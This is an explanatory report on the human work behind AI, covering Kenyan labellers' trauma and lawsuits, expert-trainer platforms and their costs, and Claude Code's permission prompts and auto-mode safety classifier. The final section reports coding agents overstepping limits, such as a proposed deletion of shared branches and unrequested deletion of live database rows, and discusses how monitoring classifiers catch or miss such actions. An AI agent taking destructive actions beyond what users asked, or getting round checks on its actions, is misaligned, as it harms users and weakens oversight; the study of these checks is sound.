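Kanyugi's work included outlining wounds in photographs of dead people so that an AI system could learn to write autopsy reports. He said he received no mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia, another Kenyan labeller, annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. In a second job, he wrote sexual messages while posing as AI companions, switching between male and female characters as an algorithm assigned them. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and lost the ability to be intimate with his wife.

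Both men are now officers of a group that campaigns for labellers. That is no reason to doubt what happened to them, but people the work harmed badly are more likely to join a campaign than people who just found it boring. The four Sama employees TIME interviewed about the OpenAI project also described lasting mental harm.

The best-known measurements of psychological harm come from content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a social network. Sama employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi until March 2023. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of the 185 former moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. Kanyanya diagnosed PTSD in all 144 and rated the symptoms severe or extremely severe in 81% of them.

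These are clinical diagnoses by a senior specialist, which makes them better evidence than press interviews. But the 144 moderators had volunteered and were seeking compensation, and there was no comparison group of moderators who were not suing or of Nairobi residents with other jobs. Many of the moderators had also come from countries with recent wars. The diagnoses are strong evidence that a large number of moderators were ill, but they don't show how common illness was among all moderators or how much of it the job caused. They apply even less to the many labellers who draw boxes around cars, though moderators are a reasonable comparison for labellers who spend their days reviewing depictions of corpses or sexual abuse.

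Companies offer warnings and counselling. Scale AI says it always warns workers about sensitive content in advance, lets them stop a task whenever they choose and runs an anonymous hotline. The option to stop is less useful to workers who earn nothing once they do. Sama's wellness sessions cannot have helped much if labellers then had to catch up on their targets unpaid.

### Why people take the work

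Sama's fixed-term staff have written contracts, paid leave and private health insurance, but its casual workers get neither the leave nor the insurance. Many Kenyans have no job with such benefits. The best evidence that the jobs help people is a randomised trial in Nairobi, published in 2021, which economists including David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran with Sama's cooperation. On average, applicants who received training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned more and were less often unemployed than applicants who received neither. The trial predates ChatGPT, and violent or sexual material could still harm workers who earn more.

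Some of the workers who criticized Sama in Fairwork's interviews had been at the company since 2021, so they presumably preferred the job to their alternatives. Another interviewee, an image annotator who joined in 2023, said that managers answered complaints by pointing out how many others wanted the job, which suggests that workers could prefer the job and still have almost no power to bargain.

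Campaigners who publicise bad conditions may therefore persuade a client to demand better ones, but they may also persuade it to leave. Labellers lost pay or jobs when Sama stopped working for OpenAI, and far more lost jobs when Meta's contract ended. SOMO proposes that clients be responsible for workers whichever supplier they use, which would reduce what clients gain by switching suppliers.

### Who answers in court

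Former moderators are pursuing two lawsuits in Kenya. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging exploitation and damage to moderators' mental health. In 2023 about 185 others challenged their dismissal, alleging that Sama made them redundant in retaliation for complaints about conditions and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. According to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, they want $1.6 billion in compensation, and Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices.

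Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not try it because it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court rejected this argument in February 2023. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled in an interim decision that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Foxglove, which supports the moderators' case, described this in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) as probably the first ruling of its kind in the world. The interim ruling does not settle who must pay, but its reasoning could apply to labellers who work in a client's software under a client's instructions.

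The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction in September 2024. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the labour court postponed a ruling in the dismissal case in February 2026, delaying progress towards a trial. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) includes a late-April summary reporting that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, though this was probably not a final award. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation in November 2026. Thirty former moderators have also sued for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) over trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

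This has taken more than four years, and the claimants had advantages that most labellers lack. They knew their client's name, had worked in the same building, and had support from a foreign legal charity.

### What labellers are asking for

Kanyugi is vice-president and Asia is secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group that had about 800 members in October 2025. It wants better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It also planned a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms. The code would be voluntary, so the association would need some way to make platforms follow it, such as public pressure on their clients.

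Collective bargaining might achieve more. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. Sama has adopted a policy allowing staff to join a union, but when Fairwork assessed the company, it had not recognised an independent workers' body and had no collective agreement. Workers told Fairwork they were afraid to organise.

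Kenya had no law specifically about data labelling in October 2025. In December 2025, Fairwork reported that parliament was considering the Business Law (Amendment) Bill 2024, which could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five workers had gone to court to challenge it. The government wants the industry to grow, and President Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion article about a different lawsuit, argues that the wish for outsourcing jobs has effectively put the government on Meta's side.

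Labellers are also organising across borders, partly because clients can move work to another country. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes the launch of Data Workers United, a network that includes workers from Kenya, Brazil, Germany and the United States. More than a hundred people joined its first online meeting in late November 2026. The network plans to offer training and support in labour disputes over the next two years.

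An international minimum standard would make moving work elsewhere less attractive. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted a convention on decent work in the platform economy. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* calls it a major step forward but finds some of its language on automated decisions vague. The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It also targets platforms, so it may do more for someone who labels images at home for a few cents each than for a salaried employee in Sama's office.

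## Expert AI trainers on online platforms

The labellers at Sama did work that a careful person could learn fairly quickly. AI companies also pay for work that requires a degree or professional training, such as writing a hard chemistry problem or correcting a model's legal advice. They often buy this work through online platforms that treat the experts as freelancers.

### Why developers want experts

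In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid anonymous online workers small amounts to rate the emotions in newspaper headlines. They found that the combined ratings of about four workers were as good as one expert's. Combining ratings works when most people can see the right answer and their mistakes are mainly slips.

Adding more raters helps much less when they cannot recognise a right answer. Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for a test called *GPQA* (2023). Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

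Experts on the platforms still compare answers, but they also produce material that developers can reuse. They write problems with known solutions, correct a model's answers, and write rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item is worth. For a question about ending a lease early, a rubric might give three points for the correct notice period and deduct five for an invented clause. An AI grader then scores answers against the rubric.

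Rubrics make it cheaper to apply expert judgment to many answers. If a lawyer charges $150 an hour and spends two hours writing a rubric, it costs $300. If the developer uses it to grade 1,000 answers, that is 30 cents per answer plus the cost of running the grader. Having the lawyer spend five minutes reading each answer would cost $12.50 per answer. But if the lawyer puts the wrong notice period in the rubric, all 1,000 answers will be graded against that mistake.

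### The firms and their workers

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that recruit coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for AI companies. It reports rates "reaching $150 an hour and beyond", but these are at the top of the market, and a typical trainer earns less.

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment tool and now supplies experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In November 2026 it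 raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

In announcing that investment, Mercor's chief executive wrote that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $82 for each of five million people over six months. At $100 an hour, that money would pay for about 4.1 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full time. Most of the five million must therefore have done very little paid work in that period, or none.

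Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, pays independent contractors by the task to write prompts, rank answers and correct model output in subjects such as coding, physics and mathematics. It has more than 900,000 contractors, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. Scale AI also owns Remotasks, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

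Surge AI specialises in expert ratings for RLHF. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale. These revenue figures are now two years old, and neither they nor the 900,000 figure shows how many people work in a given week.

The work is unsteady even where the hourly rate is good. Scale's gig workers told Eastern Eye that their earnings varied and that tasks could disappear without notice. Some also said they received less than recruiters had promised. Scale disputes that claim and says people can choose when and how they take part.

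The platforms, too, depend on a few customers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. Trainers on Meta projects could lose their work this way as suddenly as Sama's staff did when the company lost a contract.

### What a dataset costs

The price of a set of human judgments is

number of items × raters per item × hours per item × hourly rate.

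If comparing two chatbot answers takes five minutes, 100,000 comparisons with one rater each take about 8,333 hours. At $20 an hour, that costs about $167,000, or $500,000 with three raters per comparison. The table shows the costs at other rates.

| Hourly rate | One rater per item | Three raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 (what OpenAI paid Sama) | $104,000 | $313,000 |
| $15 (median wage in a survey of US data workers) | $125,000 | $375,000 |
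| $20 | $167,000 | $500,000 |
| $150 (high expert rate) | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| $225 (the same expert with a platform's share added) | $1.88 million | $5.63 million |

In the last row, the client pays $225 for the expert to receive $150, assuming the platform keeps a third of the client's payment, as Mercor roughly does.

Five minutes is also short for expert work. Code reviewers in OpenAI's CriticGPT study typically spent about fifty minutes on an answer. At that pace, 100,000 judgments at $150 an hour would cost $12.5 million with one rater per item, not counting the platform's share.

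On a fixed budget, a higher hourly rate means fewer comparisons or less time on each. The $167,000 that paid for 100,000 comparisons at $20 an hour pays for only 1,111 hours at $150. That is enough for about 13,300 comparisons at five minutes each, or all 100,000 at 40 seconds each. Forty seconds is too short to check a legal argument, so the buyer may instead have fewer items rated, use one rater per item rather than three, or have an AI judge do most of the work.

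Three people who each spend 100 seconds on an item can be more accurate than one person who spends five minutes, at the same cost. If the slower rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of the three does better as long as each of them is right more than about 71% of the time and their errors are independent. But hurried raters are likely to rely on the same shortcuts, such as trusting a confident tone, and a vote will not correct the errors they share.

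Dropping the second and third rater also means that a developer cannot tell easy items from ones that raters would disagree on. The dataset still looks complete, which makes this saving attractive to a buyer who has promised a certain number of items.

### Data workers in the United States

Many people who train AI in rich countries earn far less than $150 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

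Unpaid time lowers the effective hourly wage. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week earns $13.59 for each hour at the computer, and someone who waits eight earns $11.76. The study also lists unpaid training time as a problem.

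Some workers get an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Overall, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The study also criticises unclear evaluation metrics. Raters who don't know how the company scores their work can only guess whether it wants careful or fast answers.

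These are workers' own reports, from a survey by organisations that campaign for them. Nobody has a list of all US data workers to draw a random sample from, and people with grievances may have been more willing to answer. Even a random sample of 160 would leave most of the percentages uncertain by up to eight points either way. The figures on pay and waiting are still useful because workers know these things first-hand.

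The study concludes that workers' lack of control leads to "higher-risk AI systems", although it did not score anyone's labels. Workers who say they had too little time are probably right that they made more mistakes, but it is unknown how many more they made or whether later checks removed them.

Time allotments matter most when pay depends on them. A lawsuit against Scale AI alleges that employees get no pay for time beyond a task's set allotment, according to Gazetteer SF, which notes that it is unclear how the company's software works. Suppose a platform pays a flat $10 for a task, based on 20 minutes at $30 an hour. A trainer who takes 40 minutes because a claim needs looking up earns $15 an hour, while one who skips the check and finishes in 10 minutes earns $60 an hour unless the platform detects the omission.

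### The complaints over Outlier

Platforms therefore have reason to watch what their workers do, and Outlier's methods are now in dispute. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, each on behalf of one worker. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Rijo (2026) explains that Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

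One of the complaints' three allegations is that advertising and analytics tools from outside companies track people while they work. Reuters, which saw the complaints, reported as many as 19 trackers. A recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn and Google, among others, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of the whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which cites the Reuters report.

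The complaints also object to identity checks. Workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona, and noyb says Outlier repeats the checks without explanation. Four workers asked for the data Scale held on them and got no answer, according to noyb.

Scale told Reuters that the allegations are "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It says it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson also described a separate tool, which contributors switch on themselves, that records time and screen activity on some projects.

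*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines Scale's Outlier notice of 19 August 2026 about this screen-monitoring tool. The tool takes a picture of the screen about once a minute and can capture other tabs and private messages. According to the notice, Scale justifies the monitoring under the GDPR by "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automated detection, in severe cases after a single picture.

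That notice covers only the screen-monitoring tool, not the outside trackers or the face scans. A platform that sells expert judgment has good reason to check that the doctor who passed its test is the one doing the work. It is much harder to see why that check would require sending data to LinkedIn, so noyb's case looks stronger there. As of 3 November 2026, no regulator had made a finding, and noyb had given no date for a decision.

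### Experiments on pay, time and training

Experiments can test whether better conditions produce better labels by randomly assigning workers to different conditions and scoring their work. The results on pay are mixed. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied how much online workers were paid to sort images and solve word puzzles. Workers who were paid more did more tasks, but not more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate apparently did not feel generous.

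In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues tested bonuses for good work instead of higher pay for everyone. They found that a bonus improved quality if it was large enough to notice and the task was "effort-responsive", meaning that trying harder improves the work. Proofreading is one such task, because a second reading finds more errors. On other tasks the bonus made no difference.

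Trying harder should improve raters' checks of a chatbot's facts more than their judgments of its tone. But effort is of limited help when raters lack knowledge or have already seen a persuasive answer. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers even when a correct verdict earned them an extra $15.

These experiments don't test how high pay changes who applies, which may be its main effect. Mason and Watts varied the pay of people who were already looking for small online tasks. A platform that offers $150 an hour instead of $15 can attract practising doctors. Comparing the labels from people hired at each rate would show the value of recruiting doctors, but not whether the same doctor works more carefully for $150 than for $75.

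Tight time limits make people much less accurate when the evidence is long. *QuALITY* (2022), by Pang, Parrish and colleagues, is a set of questions about long passages. People without a tight limit answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while those with 45 seconds to skim the passage could answer only about half. The gap is partly by design, because the question writers earned more for questions that hurried readers got wrong.

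On simple tasks, people can work very fast without making the final labels less accurate. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna and colleagues flashed images past workers so quickly that mistakes were inevitable. They corrected for these mistakes by showing the images to several people in different orders and modelling the delay before people pressed the key. This often made labelling about ten times as fast as an ordinary majority vote. The method works because someone who misses a dog in one fast sequence will probably see it in another. Repetition doesn't help when a rater needs to look up a drug interaction and has no time to do so.

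Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, gave some workers a screening test and training before they labelled text and images. Both measures clearly improved accuracy. Practice may also help. It probably did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, though nobody there assigned raters to practise. If training has a similar effect on the US data workers' tasks, providing it to the 87% who say they lack it could be an inexpensive way to improve their accuracy.

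All of the randomised evidence here comes from short tasks and general online workers, most of it from before ChatGPT, so we can infer little from it about a physicist who spends three hours on one problem. A platform could fill the gap fairly cheaply by giving half its raters five minutes per item and the other half ten, and planting an error in every tenth item. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted errors in each group, or 7,000 items altogether. At $20 an hour, the raters would cost $17,500, about a tenth of the price of the single-rater dataset above. The platform would need somewhat more items if a few raters each judged many of them.

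### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater short of time can also hand the task to a chatbot. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text.

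A larger follow-up that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated chatbot use at about 30% when the instructions did not mention chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries written with chatbots were good but resembled one another. Workers who were asked to avoid chatbots included fewer of the important details in their summaries.

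Later figures are similar, though they come from different tasks. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants on a research platform admitted to having used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. People may under-report something they think is against the rules. Models have become much better since 2023, so the early estimates are not a guide to how many people do this now.

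AI-generated answers have become harder to detect. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that took surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless people and bots. Passing such a check no longer shows that a person, rather than an AI, read the question.

There is little evidence from expert platforms. Inc. magazine reported in 2025 that internal Scale AI documents described contributors on a Google project submitting gibberish and text from ChatGPT. Scale disputed the article. The Brazilian fact-checkers who asked ChatGPT for answers are another example, but neither account reliably shows how common this is. Most of the measurements concern written text, where chatbot use leaves traces of style, but it leaves almost no trace when a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot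 and clicks on the one it picks.

When a rater submits a chatbot's answer, the client pays human rates for an AI judge's rating. Adding raters also helps less, because ratings that look independent may come from the same chatbot. If a third of raters use the same chatbot, at least two of the three raters on an item will be using it about 26% of the time, and its rating will then decide the majority.

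Gold labels may not reveal that a rater is copying an AI's answers. On DeepMind's fact-checking task, the AI was more accurate than individual people, so a rater who copied it would have scored higher than an honest one. A platform that dismisses its lowest scorers would therefore keep the rater who copied. Screenshots taken once a minute could show a chatbot in another tab, but not one on the worker's phone. Paying for enough time to do the task might reduce the temptation to copy, though none of these studies tested that.

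### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts can also be wrong when they write the gold labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built with Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

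A question qualified for review only if leading AI models failed to answer it correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified. Graduate-level reviewers then commented on each one, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. The instructions did not require reviewers to fully verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

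That first filter let wrong answers through, because a model that answers correctly will "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and models failed nearly all of those, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong answers. Five minutes would then be very little time to find the errors.

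FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions for *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). Its AI agent searched the literature, and human experts judged a sample of 150 questions. Published research contradicted the official answer in 29% of the sample and supported it in 51%. The rest depended on assumptions. Given the sample size, the true share of contradicted answers could plausibly be between 22% and 37%.

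One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists expect it to be a solid rather than a gas, and it is doubtful that it counts as terrestrial matter. A trick question like this qualifies because AI models get it wrong, but answering "radon" does not show ignorance of chemistry.

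The exam's organisers reached lower figures. They estimated in an audit that experts disagreed with about 15% of the public questions, and a separate review of biology, chemistry and health found about 18%. They had already removed some questions after asking the public to report errors, and they set up a version of the exam that they can keep correcting. Disagreement between experts does not prove an error, and the audits covered different questions and used different standards. Even the lowest figure matters, because developers use the exam to compare models whose scores are a few points apart.

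*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project by another team, reviewed the whole exam. It confirmed roughly 650 questions unchanged, revised about 1,150 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concerned the wording or the explanation, so these numbers do not mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. On the questions that had contained errors, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the corrections, because many of their correct answers had been marked wrong under the faulty labels.

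Nobody gave the same reviewers more time and counted the errors they caught, so the effect of the five-minute rule is unclear. The requirement to defeat AI models and the prizes for doing so may have mattered as much. *GPQA*, by contrast, paid question writers a bonus when other experts in the field independently reached the same answer, so a writer with a wrong answer usually missed out on it.

Having two experts independently solve each of the exam's 2,500 questions would have cost $750,000, one and a half times its prize fund, assuming each expert spent an hour per question at $150 an hour.

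## Developers approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use a coding agent have to judge its outputs, as paid raters and expert trainers do, but each judgment interrupts the work they are trying to finish. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit a project's files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to erasing them. *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes a Manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer reads the proposed command and approves or refuses it.

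Most of these commands, such as those that run tests, are harmless, but a few could do lasting damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent proposed a command that would delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

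Users can also start in plan mode, where the agent studies the project and writes a plan before changing any code. The user then approves the plan or sends it back with comments.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

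A high approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is catching dangerous commands. Let p be the share of commands that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous commands the reviewer refuses, and f the share of safe commands the reviewer refuses. The reviewer then approves a share 1 − pc − (1 − p)f of all commands. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses all of those and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of commands. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands at random also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones.

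The comparison with plans is also inconclusive. People normally ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it, using a button labeled "No, keep planning". The 39% rejection rate suggests that they read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

Other usage data are better evidence that people tire of prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

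In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If these reports are accurate, a developer could approve hundreds of test runs with little attention and still stop a harmful command.

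### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that checks an agent's proposed actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

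Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like automation complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly may also have seen more prompts before the dangerous command appeared, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

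Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some probably never read the prompt. Others may have read it without understanding it, or may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, which need different remedies.

### Requiring both approvals

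Keeping the human prompt as a second check on the classifier would have stopped few additional commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic reports that testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
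| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, 943 commands would have been stopped, six more than with the classifier alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but all 1,053 testers would have had to answer prompts throughout their sessions.

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). A shortfall that large would rarely arise by chance. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too, as in the earlier example of two reviewers who both struggle with the hard errors.

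The overlap matters less than the testers' low catch rate. Even 16 extra catches would have raised the total to only 90.5%, while a person who caught 60% of what the classifier missed would have raised it to 95.6%.

The table also shows a risk in letting people overrule the classifier. If testers had reviewed its blocks with no more care than they gave ordinary prompts, they would have allowed 800 of the 937 dangerous commands. People would presumably be more careful if a message told them that the classifier had blocked the command, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

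### How far the experiment carries

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a folder. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers whose own databases are at risk may well refuse dangerous commands more often than these testers did, but the refusal rate would have to be much higher to reach 89%.

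Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Anthropic recorded the testers' decisions, which strengthens the evidence, but the announcement does not list the dangerous commands. If those commands resembled the types Anthropic had already told the classifier to block, the comparison would favour the classifier.

The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for either side. Anthropic's earlier account gives one for an older version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with those rates would correctly block about 8 of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. A false block usually causes little disruption, because the agent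 receives a reason and tries another way.

False blocks were far more common in an outside test with vague requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. A request might name the files to delete without telling the agent to leave other people's files alone. Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 actions outside the intended scope and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The checker in OpenAI's Codex allowed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions and blocked 12 of 116 authorised ones.

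These numbers are small, and in most cases the classifier had no access to the rule. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could touch and where, Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 16 to 2, and false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The unchanged requests gave 16 misses this time instead of 13 because the classifier's verdicts vary between runs.

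A developer usually knows which files are theirs, so their review can add the most when their request to the agent was vague. Anthropic's experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user had meant, and Yang and colleagues did not test people. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how well developers notice that an agent has misunderstood them.

### Harm in real sessions

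Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval.

Users were not randomly assigned to manual or automatic approval. Cautious people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, the rates would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. The data are consistent with automatic approval being safer, but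 are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### What people still decide

Anthropic calls automatic approval "auto mode". It became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

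In auto mode, Claude Code generally lets the agent read files and edit the project without approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them.

The user still chooses the task and its limits. If the user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier should block attempts to send code to the shared server. But the classifier rereads such limits from the conversation each time, so they can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A "deny" rule in the settings is safer. Users can also write "ask" rules for commands they want to approve themselves.

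According to the documented order of checks, a command that matches an "ask" rule appears to go to the user instead of the classifier. A developer who adds the rule for extra safety may therefore be replacing the classifier with a weaker check, their own review. The rule could still be worthwhile if it produces only a few prompts a week and the developer knows what to look for.

Users also decide the cases that auto mode cannot resolve. They can review blocked actions and approve one to be retried. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. The user is then judging the kinds of actions that the classifier keeps rejecting, and may be impatient to get the agent moving again.

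Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. In its earlier account, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment does not contradict this advice, because it tested people in the middle of routine prompts, not someone who had sat down to check one database change. But it suggests that such careful reviewers are less common than a company with an approval button might assume.

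### Fewer prompts and better evidence

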